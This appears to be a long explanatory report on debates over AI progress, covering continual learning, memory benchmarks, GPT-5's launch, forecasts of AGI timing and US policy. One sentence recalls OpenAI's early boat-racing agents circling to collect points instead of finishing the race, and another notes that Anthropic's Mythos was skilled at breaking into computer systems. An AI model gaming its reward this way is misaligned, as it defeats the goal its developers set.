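The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to the objection through using language models. In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he described spending over a hundred hours building small tools with them for jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, at which he rated the models five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing what worked, but he could only rewrite a model's instructions. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and handing the next one a page of notes.

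Patel therefore thought that if progress stopped in 2025, AI would eliminate less than a quarter of white-collar employment, no matter how much data developers collected about each job. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also argued from AI laboratories' spending on practice environments of the kind Ng describes. If models will soon learn on the job, this preparation is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent. He accepted that for common tools, teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately, but said most jobs also depend on knowledge specific to one workplace. He recalled a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily be trained to do this.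 Patel answered that somebody would have to build that training for the way her laboratory prepares slides, and then do the same for her next small task.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to the June essay, thought the gap between human and AI learning was one of degree. People seem to learn on the job by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. Models were worse at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but were improving at both. He also doubted that learning was the main bottleneck for most useful tasks. In 2025, agents could not match a software engineer given three hours, and he blamed confusion and poor planning more than a failure to learn.

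Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, goes further than Patel. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (September 2025) summarises his view that no amount of scaling will let language models learn on the job, so AI needs a new architecture that will make a separate training phase unnecessary. He has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, a more favourable assessment than the podcast's label of "dead end". He also calls catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose old knowledge when it trains on something new, "totally curable".

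Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that the remaining problems were tractable but difficult. According to Fortune (2025), he thought AGI was at least a decade away and that companies were exaggerating what their agents could do. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noticed that Karpathy's standard for an agent was something one could hire like an employee or an intern. Willison had accepted 2025 as "the year of agents" the day before, but he was using a different definition, so the two disagreed less than it appears.

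Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is more concerned with how well models apply what they learn to new situations. He told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected a return to an age of research, this time with bigger computers.

The gap in data efficiency between people and AI is easiest to see in driving. A reporter for Transformer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence in Florida, while the model in Waymo's driverless taxis has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the reporter had driven about 1,500 miles, so Waymo's model has had over 130,000 times as much practice on real roads. This comparison overstates the gap, because the reporter had already spent years learning to see and move. Waymo's system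 is not a language model, so the inefficiency seems to be a problem with deep learning in general. A researcher who replaced language models with another kind of neural network could easily end up with the same problem.

### Long context, notes and retraining

Developers have several ways to work around frozen weights. A model's answer depends on its context, which is all the text available to it at the time, so a correction early in a session can improve what follows. When Patel wrote essays with a model, its first suggestions were bad, but it began to offer good ones after he had rewritten a few paragraphs. The improvement was lost when the session ended.

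The harness can carry over some of a long session by condensing it into a summary or letting the model keep notes in a file. Anthropic reports that such files improved Claude Fable 5's play in the card game Slay the Spire three times more than they improved the older Opus 4.8's, which suggests that newer models make better use of notes. But summaries lose information. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often reversed an optimisation the two had worked out together because the summary omitted the reason for it.

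Finally, the developer can retrain the model. Replying to Patel's June essay, a forecaster who worked on the scenario *AI 2027* expected developers to retrain more and more often, until they were adding data from the job every week and then every day. He gave even odds that this kind of flexible learning would arrive by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date.

People hopeful about these methods think Patel and Sutton are looking for learning in the wrong place. The newsletter Interconnects called continual learning, as Patel presents it, "a systems problem rather than a learning problem", and predicted that good context management would produce something that feels like rapid adaptation by about 2027. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* similarly argues that the whole system can learn even if the language model inside it doesn't.

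*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea with six series of related tasks. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns more reward for using fewer. An agent that remembers the oddities needs fewer queries over time. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

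To separate learning from general ability, they ran each system twice, once with its memory and once with a fresh start on every question. The normalised gain is

g = (R_memory − R_fresh) / (R_max − R_fresh)

where each R is an average reward and R_max is the highest possible. A system that scores 0.40 fresh and 0.55 with memory, out of 1, has captured 0.15 of a possible 0.60, a gain of 25%. The table shows seven of the 12 systems.

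| Form of memory | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, with automatic summaries | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Model's own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Automatic retrieval of stored memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Playbook updated after each task | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
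| Model's own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Keeping the whole history worked at least as well as most of the purpose-built memories and usually cost less. The exception was automatic retrieval, which matched it with GPT-5.4. Agents often kept an early mistake despite feedback that their answers were wrong. Results also varied widely by task. Claude Code's gain reached 65.1% in forecasting furniture sales, but no system learned much from a series of medical studies full of misleading correlations.

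These agents clearly learned something with frozen weights, but they missed most of the possible improvement. It is hard to judge how bad a 25% gain is because nobody has published how people do on the same tasks. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard still had no human baseline in late November 2026. The newest model it listed was Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026. A better harness and a newer model improved scores on the ARC games so much that these results are weak evidence about the best systems at the end of the year. The benchmark's longest series has 120 short tasks, so it also can't show what happens over six months in a job.

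### Training after release

Developers can change a model's weights after release, but it is hard to add knowledge without making the model forget some of what it has already learned. *CLaaS* (2026), which proposes training models on feedback from their use, cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as language models grow, so scaling alone may not fix it. To counter forgetting, its method trains the model on stored experiences along with new ones.

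*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), led by researchers at Berkeley, compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Two rewrite the model's instructions without changing its weights. Others include ordinary fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning, and self-distillation, in which the model trains on new material with a penalty for moving away from its own earlier answers.

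Self-distillation did best when the model had to learn three unrelated subjects in turn. It was the only method that left the model at or above its starting score in all three. With one of the instruction-rewriting methods, the model gained almost 40 points on financial questions, then lost nearly all of them when it moved on to biology.

The ranking changed when the model had to learn facts that had changed in Wikipedia from month to month. Self-distillation lowered the model's score on unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning did best among the weight-changing methods, improving scores by an average of 1.6 points without a comparable loss elsewhere. But reinforcement learning did badly at predicting share prices from company reports, where the reward is mostly noise, while self-distillation did well. No method in the study could handle all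 these kinds of change, as a worker has to, often in the same week. The study used a single small model without its reasoning mode, so larger models may behave differently.

Forgetting may also be less complete than it looks. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught models from the same family 20 facts one after another. Sometimes a model stopped using an earlier fact but still gave it a raised probability, which suggests that part of the problem is retrieving the fact.

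Developers would have a reason to freeze their models even if they had a perfect learning method. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is the loss of certification. Safety reviews, benchmarks and integration tests apply to one set of weights, and if the weights change, those results no longer describe the model in use. The paper proposes a way for a model to learn without changing the released file. It supports seven of the eight steps in its argument with a proof or measurements, but the eighth is still open.

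Developers also have a commercial reason to keep a model's weights frozen. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten observed that each company would need its own copy of a model that learns at work, and that the copy would have to start again whenever the developer released a better one. There is little point in doing this while new models appear every few months. Frozen weights are therefore partly a technical limit and partly a choice, which could change quickly if customers wanted something else. Developers can't as easily choose to make models learn from less data. Another commenter imagined an assistant that learns 100 times more slowly than a person and needs 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that a colleague picks up in five or ten. Thousands of copies could pool their experience of common tasks, but that would not help with tasks specific to one workplace, such as one laboratory's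 slides.

### Companies betting on another method

Some researchers have left the large laboratories to look for a more fundamental change, as LeCun did with his world models. David Silver, who led Google DeepMind's reinforcement learning research from 2013 to 2026, raised over $1 billion in April for a company called Ineffable Intelligence. He wants AI to learn entirely from its own experience, without imitating human data. His best evidence is AlphaZero, which taught itself chess. Silver expects reinforcement learning to produce intelligence itself, whereas in a language model it mostly refines what the model absorbed from text.

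Ineffable has no product and probably won't for a long time, according to Transformer. AlphaZero's approach is also hard to apply to office or hospital work. Chess has exact rules, so a program can easily play millions of games, and every game has a clear result. Most jobs have neither advantage. A badly chosen reward can also teach the wrong thing, as OpenAI found early on when agents in a boat-racing game circled to collect points and never finished the race. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs the research organisation Convergent Research, thinks that models trained on human writing inherit roughly normal human values, and that the world may have "dodged a bullet" when companies commercialised those models first.

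Sutton's Oak Lab similarly aims to build a trillion-parameter network that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. The lab rejects synthetic data as "a big mistake", arguing that the world is too complex for any simulator to capture and that a learner must keep correcting its approximations.

Neurosymbolic start-ups are betting on the kind of hybrid that Marcus sees in the recent mathematical results. Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, compares a language model to a net that has small holes however finely it is woven. He argues that because the model's structure is fixed, it can recombine what it has stored but can't produce a truly new idea. His company, Unreasonable Labs, raised $13.5 million in March 2026 to generate scientific hypotheses. In an early demonstration, an engineer asked for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light,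 and the company says its platform produced a successful design based on the scales of a butterfly's wing.

Transformer's reporter and editor each gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and got designs that, to their untrained eyes, looked similar. Scientists have published papers on such structures for decades, so the demonstration doesn't show an idea that a language model couldn't produce.

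None of these companies has yet published a system that learns on the job better than a language model with notes. They are young, and a good idea can look unimpressive at first, so this is weak evidence that they will fail. But it means their funding is better evidence of investors' hopes than of what the technology can do. The large laboratories are hedging too. OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, to study new architectures.

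### How big a change, and how soon

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that AGI would not necessarily be distant even if sceptics are right that language models can't become AGI. He says it depends on how deep a change is needed. He treats the history of AI as a family tree, from neural networks in the 1950s through modern deep learning around 2010 and the transformer in 2017 to chatbots in 2022 and long reasoning in 2024. AGI might branch off at any of these points. LeCun would go back to 2017, keeping deep learning but replacing the language model, and Marcus would go back further.

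Alexander then estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, the chance of lasting at least another t years is

P = T / (T + t)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the median wait for an idea of the same size is nine more years. For an idea as big as deep learning, it is 16 years. There is a 25% chance that the idea arrives within a third of that time, which is three years for one the size of the transformer and about five for one the size of deep learning. Alexander points out that people who expect language models to suffice also tend to predict AGI in three to five years. He regards the rule as an upper bound on the wait because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast.

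The rule is crude. Alexander dates the multilayer perceptron, an early layered network, to 1967 and modern deep learning to 2010, 43 years later. Someone applying the rule in 2009 would have given a 2% chance of a breakthrough within a year, and one came in 2010.

A more serious problem is that the rule estimates when the *next* big idea will arrive, and that idea may not be the one AGI needs. The transformer was a big idea and, if the sceptics are right, it wasn't enough. Researchers have already solved several problems that Patel once thought were all that stood between AI and AGI, including general understanding and reasoning. He expects significant progress on continual learning by 2030, and then expects people to discover again that something else is missing. If only half of all transformer-sized ideas would supply what AGI needs, Alexander's 50% chance of such an idea by 2035 becomes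 a 25% chance of one that would.

Alexander also argues that a new method could be put to use faster than the transformer was. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers. Greenblatt's figures support this argument. He estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime and expected training runs of 10^27 operations soon, over 3,000 times as many. If someone found a method as efficient as the brain in both data and computation, the hardware to go well beyond human level would already exist.

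Getting enough data could take longer. The head of Odyssey, a start-up that has raised $310 million for world models, describes today's general-purpose world models as "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". These models will need much more first-person video of ordinary tasks, which is scarcer than text, so start-ups now pay people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry. A new method that needed unfamiliar data would not simply resume from where language models stopped, which is what Alexander expects a new method to do. Patel adds that the computation used in training can't keep growing more than fourfold a year beyond this decade. He thinks that if AGI hasn't come by about 2030, the chance of it arriving in any given year will fall sharply.

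### Language models as researchers

An AI system might come up with the missing idea. Marblestone says scaling needn't solve continual learning directly, because a scaled-up model "might invent a way to solve continual learning". He doesn't expect this soon, since he thinks it will be hard for language models to go beyond the methods that produced them. Others are betting on automated AI researchers within a year or two.

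Patel finds the idea "super implausible" if those researchers still lack a child's ability to learn. He compares it to a shopkeeper who loses money on every sale but hopes to make it up in volume. People have looked for the algorithm behind human learning for most of a century, and he doubts that a million copies of a worse learner would find it. Yet in October 2025 he had said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected language models to reach AGI first and then build successors along the lines Sutton proposed.

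The December objection is weaker than it sounds, because a researcher can work out how to build an ability without having it, just as engineers who can't fly design aircraft. The mathematical results of 2026 show that models with frozen weights can find proofs that people had failed to find for decades, when the models can make many attempts and check each one. Researchers can check learning algorithms in a similar way, by training a network with a new method and measuring what it remembers. But each test takes time and computation, and a method that works on a small network may fail on a large one, whereas a proof checker's result doesn't depend on scale. Research on learning is therefore less suited to repeated attempts and checking than mathematics is, though much better suited than problems with no test at all.

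### Putting the chances together

The inference from "language models can't be AGI" to "AGI is far off" contains a hidden number, which is the chance that researchers find another way in time. Let s be the chance that present methods suffice, a the chance of AGI by 2035 if they do, and b the chance of AGI by 2035 if they don't. Then

P(AGI by 2035) = s × a + (1 − s) × b

A sceptic who gives present methods only a 25% chance, with a = 80% and b = 40%, gets a total of 0.20 + 0.30, or 50%. If b is only 10%, the total is 0.20 + 0.075, or 27.5%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. The table keeps a at 80% and varies the other two.

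| Chance that present methods suffice | Total if b = 40% | Total if b = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 10% |
| 25% | 50% | 27.5% |
| 50% | 60% | 45% |

Someone who is certain that language models are a dead end still gets 40% in the middle column. To conclude that AGI is unlikely by 2035, the sceptic has to defend a low value of b, and a list of things language models can't do is not enough. Several people who make the frozen-weights objection don't conclude that AGI is distant. In December 2025 Patel thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years and expected AGI within a decade or two.

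The view of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is close to the one in the bottom row. In a 2026 interview that Transformer quotes, he said existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", and he gave a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

The value of b also depends on why language models fall short. If they become excellent programmers and mathematicians and lack only the ability to learn on the job, they could speed up the search for a successor, and b should be fairly high. If they stall in every area, they will help less, and investors may lose patience, which would also leave rival approaches with less money and computing power.

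## The launch of GPT-5 and the reaction to it

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, nearly two and a half years after GPT-4. The model had improved about as much as expected from existing trends, but the launch went badly. Within about a month, critics, journalists and White House officials had presented it as evidence that scaling no longer worked or that AGI was not near. By December, programmers were handing whole projects to newer language models, and opinion had shifted back.

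### Earlier announcements of a wall

In March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Gary Marcus had published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus. He argued that scaling laws describe how well models predict words, not how well they understand them, and that such regularities can stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had. He thought deep learning might already be near the point of diminishing returns, because larger models were faltering on reasoning, common sense and truthfulness. As evidence that AI needs explicit symbols, he cited a contest in the dungeon game NetHack, where a purely symbolic program had beaten the best neural networks by three to one.

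GPT-4 came out a year later and reasoned much better than its predecessors, so anyone who took the title of Marcus's essay as a forecast for the next few years was badly misled. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. That claim has held up better, since developers did not rely on size alone.

In November 2024, press reports described disappointing gains from the newest large models. The investor Marc Andreessen said that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities", as Marcus (2025) recounts in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*. The reports implied that progress would slow, but a month later o3 made its breakthrough on ARC-AGI-1. Progress had probably sped up before the reports appeared, since Epoch AI's index of benchmarks rose twice as fast after April 2024 as before, according to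 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*. The reports may well have been right that larger models and more text were bringing smaller gains, but the laboratories had found something else to scale.

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, the large and expensive model that did badly on ARC-AGI-1. Eight days before the release, Marcus had written that pure scaling had failed and that AI investors should expect a major correction, possibly soon. OpenAI did turn away from very large models for its next flagship. But greater size still helped, though it had become expensive. Anthropic went back to very large models in 2026 with Claude Mythos, which is rumoured to be about five times the size of its earlier Opus models. Mythos performed well above Anthropic's previous trend, as Rob Wiblin explains in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000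 Hours podcast.

### What OpenAI released

The name GPT-5 covered several models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), a fast model answered most questions, a slower one called GPT-5 thinking worked longer on hard ones, and a program called a router chose between them. Subscribers to the most expensive plan also had access to GPT-5 pro, which used even more computation on each answer.

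OpenAI had encouraged high expectations. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the company was "now confident" it knew how to build AGI, as Goldman (2025) recalls in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*. He called GPT-5 a "significant step" towards AGI, according to Fortune's *GPT-5 is finally here* (2025), and the launch announcement compared using it to chatting with a friend with "PhD-level intelligence". The name raised hopes further, because earlier models with whole-number names had been much larger and more capable than their predecessors.

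GPT-5's improvement looked bigger against some older models than others. The table uses OpenAI's results, which Weights & Biases' *GPT-5 Benchmark Scores* lists side by side.

| Test | GPT-4o | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 30.8% | 69.1% | 74.9% |
| MMMU (university-level problems with images) | 72.2% | 82.9% | 84.2% |

GPT-5 was a large advance on GPT-4o, but o3 had already achieved 87% of the gain on the first test and 89% on the second. GPT-5 was also only slightly ahead of its rivals. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 74.5% on SWE-bench, about two tasks behind GPT-5 out of the 477 that OpenAI used. Near the top of a scale, though, a gain of a few points can mean a large drop in errors. GPT-5 scored 94.6% on a competition mathematics exam and o3 scored 88.9%, so GPT-5 gave about half as many wrong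 answers.

Much of the advance was in efficiency and reliability. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-5 thinking outperformed o3 while writing 50% to 80% fewer tokens, and its answers were about 80% less likely to contain a factual error. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The gains in reliability concern confident falsehood, the fault that critics most often call inherent.

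Altman said that OpenAI could have made "another giant model" but had too few chips to serve everyone who would want it, so it aimed for a smart model that was cheap to run. OpenAI did not publish GPT-5's size. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, pointed to considerable evidence that it was smaller than GPT-4.5. However, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt counted GPT-5 among several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. Both may be right, because a model can use more computation in training without having many more parameters. GPT-5 was therefore a poor test of what a much larger model could do, but it still gave some information about the returns to more training.

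Problems at launch made GPT-5 look worse than it was. The router malfunctioned, usage limits were tight, and OpenAI removed older models that people liked. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor quoted in Willison (2025), complained that a question to "GPT-5" sometimes went to the best AI available and sometimes to one of the worst. GPT-5 topped the ranking he cited when set to high reasoning effort, but at minimal effort it ranked below the older GPT-4.1. Altman restored most of the old models within 24 hours, according to RANE's *GPT-5 and the Evolution of AI* (2025).

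GPT-5 was unremarkable against longer trends. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* reported that it fell exactly on METR's curve for the length of software tasks that agents can complete. Greenblatt calculated that this length had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. In a year, it would grow by a factor of 6.5 at the 2025 rate and 3.3 at the long-run rate. He had expected somewhat more progress in 2025, and thought a one-off jump with o3 might explain the faster pace.

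### Critics and defenders

Five days after the launch, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in The New Yorker's *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (2025) that GPT-5 was the latest product to suggest that progress on language models had stalled. He was reacting to what he called bombastic rhetoric from technology executives. In his own summary of the article, *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, he cites Dario Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The article ended by asking readers to consider a near future in which AI might not improve much more. Newport's doubts about the executives were reasonable, but the technology can keep improving even if companies exaggerate what their products do.

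RANE, a firm that advises companies on risk, used an S-curve to interpret the disappointment with GPT-5. On such a curve, a technology improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. Many technologies follow this pattern, but it is hard to know where a technology is on its curve, and one product isn't enough to tell.

Marcus drew the firmest conclusion in a *New York Times* essay that September, writing that GPT-5 showed "decisively that scaling has lost steam" and calling on governments to rethink policies based on inflated expectations. He also wrote that the model failed simple mathematics questions and couldn't count reliably. The mathematician Daniel Litt replied that people can provoke such errors in leading models, but that presenting them this way was likely to mislead readers about the models' mathematical ability.

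The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) answered the essay in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, objecting that Marcus never told readers that GPT-5 was not a scaled-up model. Marcus replied that OpenAI had repeatedly implied that it would be one, and that it was surely bigger than GPT-4. If a company worth $300 billion had stopped scaling, he asked, "what does that tell you?" This is a fair point, since OpenAI presumably chose the design that gave the best return. But the design with the best return for a chatbot with 700 million weekly users, most of whom ask easy questions, may not produce the most capable model.

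Mowshowitz also found that the two men disagreed less about dates than Marcus's essay about a breaking "fever dream" suggested. Marcus had said on Twitter that he might agree with an estimate of 8 to 15 years to AGI, or 2033 to 2040.

Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, went further than Marcus, writing that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Mowshowitz thought this was reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year, but plainly false over the several years that matter for policy. The only evidence he had heard for Krishnan's claim was GPT-5. Another commentator, Prinz, pointed out that the supposed proof depended on OpenAI's choice of name. The company could have called o3 "GPT-5" four months earlier, or saved the name for the experimental model that had just won gold at the mathematical olympiad.

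### How Marcus's predictions turned out

By this point Marcus had a better forecasting record than his opponents often admitted. *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* (2025) reprints seven predictions he made about GPT-4 in December 2022. He expected GPT-4 to make foolish errors that were hard to foresee, reason unreliably, and state falsehoods fluently. Its output would not be dependable enough for other programs to use. It would not be AGI, and the problem of aligning it with human values would remain unsolved. He also predicted that language models would be at most one part of AGI. Nobody can yet check that last prediction, but the others were good forecasts, and better than Elon Musk's guess in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025.

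In November 2025 he wrote that almost all of the seven still held for every later model, that the core faults were inherent in the technology, and that ChatGPT was "a trillion dollar experiment that has failed". Unforeseeable errors and false statements have persisted, but mathematical reasoning is no longer unreliable, at least in frontier models, and agents now routinely pass a model's output to other programs. He described the models of 2022 correctly, but some of the faults he considered inherent were not.

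In the same essay, Marcus made a testable but undated forecast that if scaling was largely played out, a decline in demand was "sure to follow". Demand grew instead. Wiblin reports that the price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026, although much better chips were available. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $47 billion in May. By Marcus's reasoning, this growth is evidence that scaling was not played out. The correction he had expected in February 2025 had not arrived either.

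Marcus (2025), in *Game over. AGI is not imminent*, listed GPT-5 among that year's setbacks for language models, along with Demis Hassabis's public criticism of an OpenAI researcher for overstating what AI had done in mathematics. The researcher had exaggerated, but Marcus's timing was unlucky, because seven months later an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit-distance problem.

One of Marcus's forecasts from February 2025 has held up well. He expected longer reasoning to help with mathematics and coding, where developers can generate large amounts of checked data, but much less with open-ended work. In July 2026 Wiblin still considered this gap the strongest argument against AGI arriving soon.

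### What Washington did

On the weekend after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", as Fortune (2025) reported. He argued that several companies were competing closely, whereas the pessimists had expected one model to pull ahead of the rest and improve itself rapidly. He also said predictions of mass job losses were as overhyped as AGI.

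Decisions that resulted from this view are much harder to find. The *Financial Times* cited analysts who said that Washington no longer considered AGI a risk and had therefore turned to spreading American chips and models around the world. Mowshowitz answered in *GPT-5*, an essay from that August, that "causation doesn't run backwards in time". The administration had been pursuing market share for months and had already made a deal to supply chips to the United Arab Emirates.

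The dates support him. Trump revoked President Biden's order on safety testing on his first day back in office, in January 2025, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. He launched his AI Action Plan, which favoured rapid development, two weeks before GPT-5 came out (Fortune, 2025). Krishnan was one of the plan's main architects, according to the Milken Institute's *Sriram Krishnan*, so he had helped to set the policy before he could cite GPT-5 in support of it.

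If GPT-5 influenced any policy, the most likely one is a deal from that August that let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in return for giving the US government 15% of the proceeds. Even that link is doubtful, because White House technology staff reportedly never vetted the proposal. GPT-5 may have made officials less willing to prepare for AGI, as Transformer feared, but this is hard to verify because there is no record of rules that nobody proposed.

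A belief that AGI is near does not lead to any particular policy either. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that under both Biden and Trump, the prospect of AGI served as a reason to support American companies and leave them largely unregulated. Officials could thus defend much the same policy whether they thought AGI was near or far.

The cause of the 2026 reversal is better documented. Platformer attributes it to Mythos, which had proved so good at finding ways to break into computer systems that the government considered it a threat to national security. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its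 two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

*What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026), describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with Trump on 29 September. The accord came after the July break-in at Hugging Face and the launch of GPT-6 Astra, but the timing doesn't establish that either caused it.

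Officials could restrict Mythos without changing their minds about AGI. They needed only to see that a model could break into computers, which a system far short of AGI can do. Someone who concluded in August 2025 that AI would pose no serious security problem soon, because AGI was not close, would have been wrong even if they were right about AGI.

### Mistaking publicity for a trend

In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticised readers whose disappointment with GPT-5 had moved them towards the pair's view that AI will change society gradually. They questioned how reliable a person's evidence could have been if one update to one product changed that person's opinion of where AI is heading. They expect slow effects because organisations adopt technology slowly, even when its capabilities advance quickly, so a weak release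 doesn't support their argument. They also saw GPT-5 as something of a success because its router greatly increased the use of reasoning models, which hardly anyone had been using.

A little algebra shows why the disappointment was such weak evidence. Let T be the performance that the existing trend predicts, h the amount by which publicity exaggerates it, and e the amount by which the product actually departs from it. People expect T + h and receive T + e, so

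disappointment = (T + h) − (T + e) = h − e

The trend cancels out, so people can be equally disappointed during rapid progress and during stagnation if the publicity is exaggerated enough. Only e is evidence about the trend, and one has to measure it against earlier models, not the company's promises. On METR's curve, e was close to zero for GPT-5. Anyone who had believed Altman in January had reason to return to their earlier estimate, but not to conclude that progress had stopped.

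Even a genuinely weak model should rarely change a forecast as much as Krishnan's words implied. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that progress is stalling, and that a disappointing GPT-5 is twice as likely if it is stalling as if it isn't. After the disappointment, they should raise that chance to 46%. Raising it to 95% would make sense only if the disappointment were about 44 times as likely under a stall. GPT-5's faulty router, ambitious name and design that favoured low cost made a poor reception quite likely whether or not progress was stalling.

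Forecasters pushed back their expected dates for AGI during 2025, but GPT-5 was only one of the reasons. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date slipped from July 2031 to November 2033 over the year. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) emphasises two technical findings. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code had not made models much better at tasks such as booking a flight, and much of the recent progress seemed to come from longer and costlier reasoning. Both were far better reasons to revise a forecast than a bad launch, but the second also weakened within months, when an analysis of METR's tasks found that the cost of using AI had stayed at about 3% of the cost of a person as the tasks grew longer.

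Good releases can cause the opposite mistake. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop". Two months later, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, he described the new coding agents as a "powerful alien tool" and said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Opus 4.5 made agents useful for much more work, but without any visible breakthrough in continual learning or world models. Steady progress had probably crossed a threshold that users noticed. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours judged that opinion had probably gone too far towards calm in October and was probably going too far towards urgency again.

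People were tempted to extrapolate from Mythos in the same way. With Mythos, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index rose about as much in three months as it would previously have risen in six. If that pace had continued, AGI would have arrived in half the time. But over the next two months, progress returned to roughly its earlier rate, even though Anthropic's staff were using Mythos in their research. Wiblin attributes this single jump to Anthropic having trained a very large model earlier than the trend implied. He warns that two data points two months apart can't settle the matter.

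Periods without visible progress can also mislead. In the same July episode, Wiblin said he had once expected a renaissance in AI mathematics, but it had not happened, "at least not yet". Three months later, OpenAI posted its results on 372 open problems.

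## "AI as Normal Technology" and "AI 2027"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who saw no reason to revise a forecast because of GPT-5, had forecast gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. *AI 2027*, published two weeks earlier by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, the forecaster Eli Lifland and others, described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any person, by the end of 2027. The essay and the scenario became the best-known rival accounts of how AI will change society. They differ mainly over whether AI's abilities or the world around it will determine how fast that change happens.

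### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI "normal" doesn't imply that it is weak or unchanging. They think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical work. They also expect surprises. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they point out that the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, while AI manipulation of elections, which many people had predicted, had not materialised by September 2025.

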